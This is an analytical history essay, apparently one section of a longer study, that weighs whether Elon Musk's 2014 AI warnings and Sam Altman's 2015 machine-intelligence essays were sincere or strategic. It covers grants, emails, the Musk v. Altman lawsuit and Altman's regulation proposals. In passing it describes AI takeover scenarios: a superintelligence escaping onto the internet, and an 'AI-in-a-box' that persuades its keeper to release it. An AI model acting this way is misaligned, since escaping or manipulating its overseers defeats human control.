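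Nearly all of this comes from Musk, through his interviews with Isaacson and his own testimony. He also had a reason to tell the story in court, because a selfless origin for OpenAI supported his argument that the company had betrayed a charitable purpose. The New York Times describes a party of more than thirty people, some of whom gathered to listen, so other witnesses could confirm that the two men argued. They would be less able to say how Musk felt about the argument or whether it led him to do anything.

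### The warnings of 2014

Musk's best-known warnings began on Twitter in August 2014. Scripps News' *Why Elon Musk Is Comparing Artificial Intelligence To Nukes* dates his tweet about nuclear weapons to a Saturday, which was 2 August. The copy in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) is dated 3 August, probably because of a time zone difference. Pasick also reproduces a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but said it was increasingly probable that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

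Musk made the "summoning the demon" remark on Friday 24 October, while answering an audience question at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aerospace department. Most reports left out the question, but the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* shows that he was asked whether he had any plans to enter the field of AI. He didn't say whether he did, and replied that people should be very careful and that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He was "increasingly inclined" to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. Then he compared AI developers to the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon.

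Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage* reported that Musk could not concentrate for a few minutes afterwards. This is weak evidence that his concern was sincere, though people rarely plan to lose their train of thought in front of an audience.

The most specific warning appeared by accident in mid-November. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and author, had criticised Musk's and Stephen Hawking's fears on Edge.org, a website where scientists debate ideas, and a reply from Musk appeared briefly beneath the article. Musk wrote that only people with direct exposure to groups like DeepMind could know how fast progress towards AGI was. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. The publisher, John Brockman, took the reply down, but a reader had already posted a screenshot on Reddit.

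According to *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us* (Benson, 2014), Musk had sent the message to Brockman as a private email. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* cites a spokesperson who also said that Musk hadn't meant it for publication. If so, it is stronger evidence than the tweets, because Musk wasn't trying to impress the public with it. But Brockman had announced above Lanier's article that he was inviting comments and hoped to publish them. Musk's message also reads like a public statement, in which he assures the reader that he is "super pro technology" and isn't crying wolf about something he doesn't understand. Perhaps it was a draft that he had not yet decided to release.

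In the fuller text that SlashGear printed, Musk adds that he had "never raised this issue until recent months". Isaacson writes that Musk raised it with Page repeatedly in 2013. Musk may have meant that he had never raised it in public, which would be true to within a few months. Otherwise, either the email or Isaacson's account is wrong, and the email was written nine years before the book.

Musk also wrote in this message that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had "taken great steps to ensure safety". They believed they could stop a digital superintelligence from escaping onto the internet, he wrote, but that remained to be seen. Such praise would be odd if his purpose was to turn regulators against Google.

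Musk's timescale was unusually bold. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) summarises surveys from the time in which many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to human-level machines within ten to forty years. Musk's ten years ran out in November 2024 without the kind of disaster he had in mind, although "something seriously dangerous" is vague enough to argue about. A careful propagandist would have avoided a deadline that people could check, so the prediction fits better with real fear and Musk's habit of setting optimistic schedules.

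### What critics said at the time

Most of Musk's critics in 2014 thought he was mistaken and did not question his motives. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) wrote that he respected Musk and Hawking tremendously, but that talk of an existential threat was a "silly way of expressing anxiety" about technology. He argued that AI was not a thing that could take over, and that believing otherwise did harm. The myth led to promises that nobody could keep, followed by collapses in funding that ruined careers. It also hid the people whose work made the programs useful. Automatic translators, for example, depend on examples from millions of human translators, who are not paid for their use and are easier to forget when the program is called an intelligent being.

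That autumn, the blog Utopia or Dystopia (2014) counted Lanier and the philosopher John Searle among several prominent sceptics. Searle's "Chinese Room" thought experiment is meant to show that a computer can behave cleverly without understanding anything.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on the problem for years, replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) that some of the critics on Edge.org had misunderstood the argument. It suggested that they probably hadn't had time to read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, on which Musk seemed to have drawn heavily. In 2015 GiveWell, a charity evaluator, similarly found that many critics were attacking the idea of conscious machines with hostile emotions, when the serious worry was a machine that faithfully pursued a badly chosen goal.

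Musk was partly to blame for this confusion, because demons and Terminators suggest malice. But at a Vanity Fair conference that autumn he gave a much better example, which Business Insider quoted: a program meant to get rid of spam might decide that the best way is to get rid of humans. This is Bostrom's argument in brief, so Musk had at least understood the idea he was promoting. An opportunist could have understood it too, but would have had less reason to make the effort.

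Zuckerberg also disputed the warnings themselves, complaining in 2016 of people who "fearmonger" about AI and saying that disaster from disease or violence was much more likely. None of these critics accused Musk of frightening people for profit.

The satirical car site Autoblopnik jokingly reported that Musk had "further directed attention away" from Tesla's shaky finances by predicting killer robots. That is a different motive from recruiting researchers or burdening Google. Lanier came closer to a serious charge when he compared AI to a religion whose priests grow rich while claiming to serve a god. But his priests were the companies that ran the big computers, and he presented Musk as someone horrified by their beliefs. Musk had no laboratory of his own in 2014, so critics could hardly have suspected that his warnings served one.

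### Ten million dollars for outside researchers

On 15 January 2015, soon after attending the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. His explanation was much calmer than his answer at MIT. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying that leading AI researchers thought safety was important and that he agreed with them. These researchers included the founders of DeepMind, who had signed the institute's open letter.

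The institute invited proposals, and a review panel chose among them. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that nearly 300 applicants competed and 37 teams won. Their subjects were varied:

- Several groups, including one at Berkeley and one at Oxford, would study how a machine could learn what people want by observing them.
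- Benja Fallenstein at MIRI would work on keeping a superintelligent system's interests aligned with human values.
- Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon would try to make AI systems explain their decisions.
- Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, would study how a learning system can notice that it is in an unfamiliar situation.
- Michael Webb at Stanford would examine the economic effects of AI.
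- Heather Roff would study human control over autonomous weapons, with a grant that Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* puts at $136,000.
- Oxford and Cambridge would share $1.5 million for a joint centre on AI policy.

Musk's money covered $6 million of this first round, which left $4 million for later. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, added $1,186,000 because the panel had more good proposals than it could fund. Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, helped review the applications.

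Musk could gain publicity and the goodwill of senior academics from the gift. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) listed coverage in Wired, TechCrunch and half a dozen other outlets within a week, and some senior academics praised the programme in the institute's press release. Some of the money also went to a group with ties to him, although the panel, not Musk, chose the winners. The Cambridge half of the new policy centre was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which called Musk its adviser when it welcomed his pledge (CSER, 2015).

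However, the programme was poorly designed for recruiting staff to a future laboratory. OpenAI would mostly need experts in deep learning. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) found that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the funded projects, perhaps because strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn over the small budgets and long forms. The winners also stayed at their universities, where Google could read their results as easily as Musk could. Musk's gift did not secure the institute's lasting loyalty either. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* states that it now refuses donations from any AI company, including his own.

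The gift isn't much better explained as an attempt to get Google regulated. Most of the money was for technical research, and someone who wanted rules against Google could have hired lobbyists for far less. GiveWell worried that any work on AI risk might provoke counterproductive regulation, but expected these grants to make such regulation less likely on balance.

Musk's $10 million pledge was about five times the combined annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which each had about $1 million a year, but it was a small part of his fortune. Fox Business' *What Is Elon Musk's Net Worth?* gives Forbes's estimates of his wealth as $8.4 billion in February 2014 and $11.9 billion a year later, an average increase of almost $10 million a day. The gift was about 0.08 per cent of the later figure, equivalent to $84 for someone with $100,000. Most of his wealth was in shares that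 he could not easily spend, but the gift was still well within his means.

The terms of the gift were also cautious. GiveWell reports that Musk's contribution to the first round was capped at $6 million from the outset and had to be paid out at $2 million a year for three years. When more good proposals arrived than expected, Open Philanthropy provided the extra money. Two months before the pledge, Musk had written that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years. If he fully believed that, he might have been expected to give more of his $11.9 billion, or to give it faster. By the end of 2015 he was willing to promise up to $1 billion, but to a laboratory he would help govern.

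In the earlier worked example, a hypothetical gift to outside researchers had a likelihood ratio of 3. For Musk's actual gift, 1.5 or 2 seems more reasonable, though this is a judgement. He chose an unglamorous cause and let other people pick the recipients, which someone who believed the warnings would be more likely to do. But a non-believer with his fortune could easily have afforded the same gift for the good press.

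### Fear of AI and fear of its owners

In most of his public statements in 2014, Musk warned about AI regardless of who built it, but in private he often worried about who would own it. The worry about ownership can follow from the fear of AI itself. If Page really didn't mind machines replacing people, Google's control of AI would make that outcome more likely, and someone afraid of extinction had good reason to keep him from getting DeepMind.

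That explanation does not fit Hassabis. By Isaacson's account, Hassabis had persuaded Musk that AI was dangerous. DeepMind's founders had insisted on an ethics board when they sold the company, and they had signed the open letter that Musk cited as the reason for his gift. Yet by February 2016, two months after OpenAI launched, Musk was writing about DeepMind as an enemy.

The lawsuit made two of these emails public. On 19 February Musk told Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, though perhaps not 50. Two days later Brockman asked how far OpenAI should go to match Google's and Facebook's salaries. On 22 February Musk told him to go higher and added, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress." He wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won,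 because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

This is better evidence than anything Musk said on stage. He was writing to partners about a practical decision, and he didn't need to feign distress because, as the main donor, he could have just approved the higher salaries. He did want his colleagues to feel some urgency, as he had said in the email of 19 February, and that may explain some of the drama. But the figures show that he took the prospect of near-term AGI seriously and was ready to spend money accordingly.

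It is less clear what he feared in these emails. "One mind" might mean a single superintelligent machine that rules everybody, which is close to the outcome Bostrom feared. It might also mean Hassabis, or a company that does what Hassabis wants. Sutskever and Brockman took it in the second sense in 2017, when they wrote that Musk was concerned that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Such a dictatorship is a different danger from extinction, and the obvious remedy is for somebody else to build AGI first.

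Musk's attitude to Hassabis may have changed out of fear of AGI or, less flatteringly, out of rivalry. In January 2016 DeepMind had announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player, years before many experts expected it, which gave anyone who feared AGI reason to be more afraid of DeepMind. But Musk had also become DeepMind's competitor, and he wrote in the same email that OpenAI would "get whipped" unless it hired the best people. He probably felt both fear and rivalry, and may not have been able to say how much of his stress came from each.

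There is strong evidence that Musk sincerely expected AI to become enormously powerful. He invested in DeepMind to watch the technology's progress, tried to stop the company's sale, privately gave a timeframe and argued with a close friend about AI. The evidence that he feared extinction is weaker, because the best private record of his fear, the email of February 2016, is about who would win the race to build it. The main exception is his Edge.org message, in which he worried that even well-meaning companies would lose control of AI. He had no laboratory of his own to promote when he wrote it.

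The order of events fits both a sincere and a self-interested reading of Musk's warnings, so it helps his defenders less than they suppose. He warned the public more than a year before OpenAI existed, and the first known proposal for it came from Altman. But before he first spoke about AI on television, he had already tried and failed to stop Google from buying DeepMind. A sceptic could attribute the warnings to resentment over that failure. A believer would answer that he turned to the public once his private efforts had failed.

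Musk's 2014 warnings came too early to be explained as a recruiting tactic, because he had no researchers to hire and no donors to please at the time. Even if the warnings helped OpenAI recruit in 2015, nothing from 2014 suggests that he planned it.

There is a little more evidence that Musk had a strategic interest in regulation, since he suggested oversight at MIT and later raised the subject with President Obama. But at MIT he named no agency, threshold or exemption. Tesla was also developing self-driving technology, so a broad rule on AI could have hurt him as well as Google.

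## Sam Altman's essays on machine intelligence

Altman posted *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his blog on 25 February 2015, four months after Musk's remark about the demon. Unlike Musk, who gave his warnings a sentence or two at a time, Altman wrote his out as an argument, so readers can see what he borrowed and what he conceded.

Altman had planned to write only about regulation, which became the subject of part 2. When he showed drafts to a few people, he realised that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid. The warning therefore began as a preface to a policy proposal. This fits the regulatory reading, but Altman may also have taken the danger for granted and overlooked that other people didn't.

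### The argument of part 1

Altman opens by writing that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He thinks an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate is more certain to happen, but it would probably leave survivors, while a superhuman machine might not. He adds that people already fear most of the other big threats.

Altman has in mind the kind of machine Bostrom describes, one that wipes people out in pursuit of some other goal. He compares this to washing our hands, which we do without any ill will towards the bacteria. He calls Bostrom's book the best thing he has seen on the topic.

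He then turns to evolution. Most AI programs try to maximise a score, which he calls a fitness function. He thinks someone will probably try giving a program the goal "survive and reproduce", and that even if nobody does, survival helps with most other goals. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. If humans stop being the fittest species, he writes, they may go away, and in some sense this is "the system working as designed". He objects only as an interested party, writing that "as a human programmed to survive and reproduce, I feel we should fight it."

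Altman raises the alarm in an odd way. By Musk's account, Larry Page had also called the replacement of humans by machines the next stage of evolution. Altman accepts much of that view but sides with humans anyway, on instinct. If he had been writing propaganda, he would probably have looked for a better reason than instinct.

Altman isn't sure that people can survive. One of his four favourite explanations for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations, is that living things always end up building machines that destroy them and then hide. He doesn't know why the machines would hide, but the explanation works only if they do, because otherwise we should be able to see them.

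Much of the rest is about timing, and Altman gives reasons to expect superhuman machines both soon and much later. He notes that computer games went from Pong to virtual reality in forty years, that the brain might run on a single algorithm researchers could discover at any time, and that human brains don't look very different from those of chimpanzees. But he concedes that the same forty years brought little progress on learning and creativity, and that most of the gains came from basic search with more computing power. He concludes that it's hard to have a strong opinion on whether superhuman machines are ten or a hundred years away, but he calls it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to be sure that they will never come or are very far off.

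He also calls progress in machine intelligence a "double exponential function", because computing power and human-written programs improve exponentially and self-improving software would too. Strictly, multiplying two exponential trends gives only a faster exponential. If hardware and software each double every two years, their product doubles every year. In a true double exponential, such as 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, the doubling time keeps shrinking. That would happen if each improvement sped up the next, as in the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described. Altman probably meant this, since he warns that progress may look slow and then suddenly "go vertical".

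Altman's vagueness about dates is slight evidence that he was sincere. A founder who wanted to hurry recruits and donors would have had reason to give a nearer date, as Musk had done three months earlier when he said five to ten years. Altman wrote in part 2 that superhuman machines were "probably still decades away". But a forecast as wide as ten to a hundred years also carried little risk of being proved wrong.

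### The people who read the drafts

At the end of part 2, Altman thanks seven people for reading drafts of both posts, "especially" Dario Amodei. Two of the others had jobs related to AI risk. Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky led the Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-maker that later added funding to Musk's research programme. Altman also thanks Patrick Collison, the head of Stripe, where Greg Brockman was still chief technology officer, and two of his own colleagues at Y Combinator, Paul Buchheit and Geoff Ralston.

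Somebody who wanted to get Bostrom's argument right would have chosen readers like Muehlhauser and Karnofsky. The same list also contains a future OpenAI researcher, a future donor and the employer of a future co-founder, which a sceptic could take as a sign of strategy. But Altman's circle was small, and almost any group he consulted about AI in 2015 would have included somebody who later mattered to OpenAI. Amodei also went to Google before joining OpenAI, so if Altman meant the thanks to help with recruiting, they took a long time to work.

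### Was the alarm new?

In *AI*, a short post from 2014, Altman recalled a friend asking him which technology trend he was probably ignoring. He answered "artificial intelligence". He thought AI likely wouldn't work, but that if AGI did, it would be the biggest development in technology ever. He noted that the good companies were very secretive. He did not mention extinction, and came closest to worry when he wrote that perhaps we don't want machines that are conscious and decide for themselves what to do. He hoped for a division of labour in which computers got really good at doing and humans at thinking.

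Part 1 repeats several passages from the 2014 post, including those on the single algorithm, the surprising results of emergent behaviour and the complaint that people stop counting a task as AI once a computer can do it. Altman therefore already took AGI seriously before Musk's first public warnings that summer, and only his fear of it was new in part 1. Between the two posts, Bostrom had published his book and Musk had made the subject famous. Altman may have read the book and changed his mind, as his praise for it suggests, or he may have noticed that fear of AI now impressed people he wanted to impress. In 2014 he looks like the kind of insincere founder to watch for, who expects AGI to be powerful but doesn't worry about it, though everyone who was interested in the technology before they feared it must have looked like that at some point.

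Copies of the two blog pages show 279 responses to Altman's calm post and 174 to his frightening one. If he adopted the fear for attention, the responses on his blog gave him little encouragement.

Altman had already published a warning earlier that month, in *The Software Revolution*, where he worried mainly about lost jobs and about power passing to small groups. He argued that building an atomic bomb takes the resources of a nation, but an AI that could end human life might need only a few hundred people in an office building with laptops. The danger there is that those people might be malicious, whereas the machine in part 1, which comes from Bostrom, can be fatal even if everyone who builds it means well. The two fears are compatible, and the fear of small groups is evidence that Altman was thinking about the subject for himself and not just summarising Bostrom's book.

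Altman also tended to make gloomy forecasts about his own industry. In the same post, he predicted that software would destroy jobs and would not, by itself, be good for median wages. As president of a firm that invests in software companies, he had little to gain by saying so.

The blog contains better evidence for the recruitment reading. Altman posted a page of start-up advice between *The Software Revolution* and part 1, telling founders to hire the best people they could and eventually turn the company into a mission to which everyone was exceptionally dedicated. He called the contrast between missionaries and mercenaries "overused but true". He plainly understood that a cause helps with hiring. But he was advising founders of every kind, most of whom were not predicting catastrophe.

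After part 2, Altman published *Technology predictions*, a list of famously wrong predictions. It quotes a British space adviser who called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, and ends with a line Altman invented, in which "many otherwise smart people" of 2015 dismiss superhuman machine intelligence as ridiculous on its face. Doubters seem to have annoyed him. Many of them were AI researchers, so this was a strange way to approach them if he was already hoping to hire some.

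### How much the dates prove

Defenders of Altman rely on the fact that he published his warning before he had a laboratory. The intervals are short:

| Date in 2015 | Event | Time after part 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Altman posts part 1 | – |
| March | He asks Musk to help with an open letter to the US government | One to five weeks |
| 25 May | He first proposes a laboratory to Musk | 89 days |
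| Early June | He speaks at Airbnb's conference | About 100 days |
| 24 June | He sends Musk a detailed plan, and Musk agrees | 119 days |
| 11 December | OpenAI launches | 289 days |

The three months between the essay and the first sign of a plan matter more than the ten months between the essay and OpenAI's announcement. No public evidence dates the plan earlier. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of court and company emails, begins with the message of 25 May. Karen Hao begins her history of the company with a dinner that Altman gave in the summer of 2015. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyers entered the June plan into evidence.

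However, the lawsuit was about dealings between Musk and OpenAI, so the lawyers had little reason to look for a conversation Altman might have had with a Y Combinator partner in January. Altman also told Musk in May that he had been "thinking a lot" about whether anyone could stop AI, without saying for how long. If an earlier plan would have left a trace in the public record half the time, the lack of a trace doubles the odds that there was no such plan, which helps Altman's case but is far from decisive.

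*The Software Revolution* further complicates the question, because it already contains most of the reasoning behind the May proposal. Altman wrote there that "we can't try to stop technological progress", that it was astonishing how little serious work was under way on the threat from AI, and that "maybe we can make a good AI that stops the bad one". Starting a laboratory follows easily from those views. In May he mainly added that somebody other than Google should build advanced AI first.

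A sceptic can reasonably say that those sentences, published in February, show Altman was already moving towards founding OpenAI when he wrote part 1. But the same sentences also support the conviction reading, because in them Altman starts from the fear and reasons from it to the laboratory. If he had chosen a laboratory for other reasons and then looked for a frightening story to justify it, he would have had little need to argue his way to it in public.

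Altman wrote the essays before OpenAI existed, so he can't have invented the fear to promote a company he already ran. But he may still have been looking for a large new project and found that AI also gave him a cause. As an investor, he had a professional interest in whatever technology came next, and at lunch in 2014 he had told his friend that he thought it was AI.

### "Great companies" and the end of the world

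Altman already had a plan when he gave his most quoted warning. In early June 2015, Mike Curtis, Airbnb's vice-president of engineering, interviewed him on stage at Open Air, the company's technology conference. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, reported his remark that AI would probably end the world "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* gives a longer, more hesitant version, in which AI will "probably, most likely, sort of" lead to the end of the world and the great companies are "created with serious machine learning".

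Altman also said that if he were Barack Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. Galef (2015), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, treated the remark as sincere. Galef noted that the sum was four orders of magnitude larger than the institute's own Musk-funded grant programme, and joked about running advertisements for Altman as president.

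Journalists have mostly treated the line as a joke. TechRadar's writer says that Altman "joked", and Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, calls the line "at least partially in jest" while allowing that he often expresses real worry. It is structured like a joke, with a catastrophe in the first half and a business opportunity in the second. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* interprets the line more gently, as acknowledging a tension rather than making a forecast, and complains that people quote the first half without the second. But the second half only describes the time before the catastrophe and doesn't retract the first.

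People also joke about things they believe, and this joke was candid at least in the sense that Altman had already published the same view seriously. In part 2 he wrote that superhuman machines could solve many of humanity's problems, but that in his opinion this was "not the default case", which implies that the outcome would probably be bad.

Altman's joke about the end of the world is harder to explain as salesmanship. He ran a firm that funded start-ups and was talking to software engineers, so he had an ordinary business reason to praise future machine-learning companies, but the joke added nothing to that pitch except a laugh. It could have helped him recruit the engineers he would soon need for the laboratory he had suggested to Musk less than two weeks earlier. But he didn't mention a laboratory, and someone selling a mission to save humanity would not normally joke about humanity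 ending.

In the rest of the interview, Altman seems to have enjoyed being provocative. He said the whole economy was in a "mega-bubble" and called it a collective delusion. He also said people would rather live beside a coal plant than a nuclear one, although the coal plant is more dangerous, because they are more sensitive to "theatrical extreme risk" than to the boring, slow kind. He evidently knew that a dramatic danger gets more attention than it deserves. A propagandist could use that knowledge, but it is also the obvious objection to Altman's own warning, and a careful propagandist would not have raised it.

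Neither the joke nor the $100 billion committed Altman to anything, since he was not the president. His only claim to have put money behind his concern was that he had recently invested in a company doing "AI safety research". Neither Weinberger nor Galef named the company, and its identity has never become public. Without the name or the sum, nobody can tell whether he invested seriously, or whether the company was just an ordinary AI start-up with a cautious founder. An investment can also make money, unlike Musk's gift to university researchers. The reported investment is therefore little better as evidence of Altman's beliefs than his statements alone.

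### Did Altman copy Musk?

Musk now says that Altman's writing imitated Musk's own fears to win his trust. He was cautious at first. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), filed in a California state court in February 2024, alleged that Altman "purported" and "appeared" to share his concerns. By November, Musk was suing in federal court with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member. *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) alleged that Altman "feigned altruism" to get free capital and help with recruiting. The state suit had been mainly about breach of contract, but the federal one included fraud, and a fraud claim is much stronger if Altman was pretending from the start.

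Hao (2025) writes in *Empire of AI* that Musk would later describe Altman as having "mirrored everything Musk had ever said about the subject". The description is Musk's, but Hao is also critical of both men. She told Big Think that both already had an egotistical motive when they founded OpenAI.

Altman had a reason to court Musk. Under cross-examination in May 2026, he admitted that when the two discussed creating OpenAI, Musk was one of the country's most respected innovators, while he himself had had only modest success building a company (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

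The dates of their contacts neither prove the charge nor refute it. In the state complaint, Musk says that Altman approached him about an open letter later in March 2015. In the federal complaint, he dates the approach to early March and calls it "testing the waters". Either way, the essay came before Altman's first known approach. It could still have been bait for Musk, because Musk's views had been in the newspapers since the previous summer and the two men already knew each other. Hao says that they had met "a while earlier" and that Musk had shown Altman around the SpaceX factory. Musk also testified about meetings and dinners from the early days of their discussions of AI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that evidence filed before the trial dates their alliance on AI only to 2015.

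The wording of the essay is a better test, because a mirror image should look like the original:

| | Musk in 2014 | Altman in February 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the danger | "Our biggest existential threat" | "The greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| Picture of the machine | A demon; the Terminator | A person washing off bacteria |
| When | Five years, ten at most | Ten years or a hundred; probably decades |
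| Companies named | DeepMind | None |
| Remedy | Some regulatory oversight | Government regulation, in part 2 |

The first and last rows match, and the first is close enough to raise the suspicion that Altman was flattering Musk. But Bostrom used the word "existential" before Musk did, and anyone who had just read *Superintelligence* might have written either sentence. The other rows differ. Altman makes a point of saying that the machine need not be the "inherently evil sci-fi version", which is how Musk had been talking about it. Altman also doesn't mention Google, the company that worried Musk most, as someone trying to flatter Musk would have.

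The passage on evolution fits the charge worst of all. Musk's lawyers quote Altman's statement that "we should fight it" but leave out the preceding line, where he calls the disappearance of humans the system working as designed. In part 2 he hopes that people might make the machine "a descendent of humanity", which sounds more like Page than Musk. The lawyers also cite the 2014 post as a sign that Altman shared Musk's concerns, although it contains no warning. In the same complaint, they write that Musk's own fears "mirrored" those of Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Bill Joy, so they evidently don't think that repeating another person's warning makes it false.

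Altman's defenders can add that he published the essay for anyone to read. People who tell each listener what he wants to hear usually do it in private, where the listeners can't compare notes. Page, the founders Altman funded, and the researchers who thought the whole idea was silly could all read this essay. Muehlhauser and Karnofsky had read it in draft and knew the argument better than Musk did. Altman may still have hoped Musk would see it, since an ambitious man who had come to fear AI would have had good reason to want Musk's attention.

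A judge dismissed Musk's claims in 2026 after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU reported in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but the trial was about OpenAI's turn towards profit and did not settle what Altman believed in 2015. Judging by the text alone, he was probably sincere about the danger when he wrote part 1. The suspicion that he was mirroring Musk's views is more plausible for the messages he sent Musk that spring, when he was writing to one rich man whose opinions he already knew.

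## The 2015 calls for regulation and the postponed open letter

In the first week of March 2015, about a week after his essay on the danger of superhuman machine intelligence, Altman called on the US government "and all other governments" to regulate its development, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*. Some of the press portrayed him as a follower. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* set his remarks beside recent ones by Musk and Bill Gates, and Dataconomy ran *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* the same week.

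Altman thought governments often over-regulated technology, but he made an exception where the survival of humanity was in question. He hoped rules would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", but he didn't say who the bad guys were. The only wrongdoers he described were people who might use machine intelligence to wreck financial markets or air traffic control. A suspicious reader could count Google among the bad guys, but Altman expected most large companies to obey the law, which on paper, at least, makes Google one of the good guys.

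### Who would have paid for Altman's rules

Altman made five proposals, and their costs would have fallen on different people:

| Proposal | Who would have borne the cost in 2015 | Who might have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Governments look for groups that are training or using a significant machine intelligence, and companies periodically show regulators what their systems can do | Taxpayers; Google, lightly; a new laboratory later on | Governments, which would learn how far Google had got |
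| Beyond a certain checkpoint, developers work only on computers with no network connection, a human approves each round of self-improvement, and outsiders review parts of the code | Nobody at once; later, whoever reached the checkpoint first, probably Google | Laboratories still below the checkpoint |
| The first superhuman machine must not harm humanity, must detect rival machines without acting against them, and must otherwise have no effect on the world | Whoever finished first | Everybody else, including whoever finished second |
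| Governments fund research by groups that comply, especially research on safety | Taxpayers | Groups short of money, such as university teams and new laboratories |
| Governments plan for a long-term future alongside such machines | Hardly anybody | Nobody in particular |

The inspections would have done Google little harm, because Altman said companies shouldn't have to disclose how their systems worked. A competitor would have wanted Google to disclose its methods, which were far more useful to a rival than a regulator's knowledge of its results. Altman had remarked the year before on how secretive the good AI companies were.

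The checkpoint comes closer to the strategy of raising rivals' costs. Google would probably have reached it first, and a newcomer could have used the delay to catch up. But the newcomer would have met the same checkpoint later, since Altman suggested no exemption for small or young companies. Somebody who feared an accident would also put the restrictions at the point where machines become dangerous, whoever owned them. And Altman acknowledged weaknesses in the idea, which a lobbyist would have left out. He wasn't optimistic that such safeguards would prevent anything except accidental errors, because humans would always be the weak link. He cited the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, in which a machine that can only talk persuades its keeper to let it out.

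The rule for the first superhuman machine is the strangest of the five. It would remove most of the benefit of building that machine first, and as Altman worded it, it binds only the winner of the race. The winner's machine could watch a second one being built but could not interfere, so the rule would greatly favor a company that expected to come second.

Altman probably did not mean it that way. He may have wanted to stop the winner from taking over the world and forgotten to say what should happen next. The rule also contradicts ideas he expressed before and after it. In February he had hoped for a good AI that would stop a bad one. In June he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. If that AI turned out to be superhuman, his rule would have barred it from affecting the world, so it could not have empowered anyone. He admitted that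 nobody knew how to implement the rule, so he gave up nothing by proposing it.

The offer of public money fits the regulatory reading best. Google didn't need the money. A $10 million grant, the size of Musk's gift to safety research, would have been a fiftieth of what Google reportedly paid for DeepMind. It would also have paid ten researchers $175,000 a year, the salary OpenAI first offered, for more than five years. A new laboratory could also have complied with regulation at almost no cost, because it would have had nothing dangerous to inspect.

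However, the proposal does not exclude Google, and the obvious recipients in March 2015 were existing safety researchers, such as those at MIRI, whose director had read the draft. Altman also did not ask for public money when he planned his laboratory. In June he intended to pay its staff with salaries and Y Combinator shares, and by October he was looking for private donors. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Greg Brockman listed a "government project" as a later stage of OpenAI in July 2017, but with only question marks for the date.

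Altman expected the rules to work partly through funding, since most venture firms would not want to back a company that broke major laws. He was president of Y Combinator at the time, so he was proposing to deter investors like himself. He also cited a precedent for governments classifying private research: SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers. Someone already planning a lab that would share its research with the world would have had no reason to remind officials that they could classify it.

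Altman wanted a new agency to enforce all this, because he thought the US government had lost the technology industry's trust. He didn't ask for a place in it. He conceded that his proposals were "not nearly specific enough" and called them the beginning of a conversation. That lack of detail makes him a poor fit for Bruce Yandle's bootleggers, who care more about the details of a rule than its principle. A cynic would answer that vague rules suit anyone who hopes to help officials write the details later.

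### The letter and Demis Hassabis

Later in March, or possibly in the same week as the essay, Altman and Musk began work on an open letter to the US government about AI and asked influential people in technology to sign it. The text does not seem to be public. Most of what is known about the letter comes from Musk's lawsuits and one email from Altman.

According to Musk's state complaint, Hassabis at Google had heard from several sources by April about a letter to the President calling for regulation of AI, and told Musk so. Musk replied that regulation, if done well, "may very well accelerate AI in the long term". He argued that without the comfort of oversight, an AI might cause great harm and the public would then want research banned.

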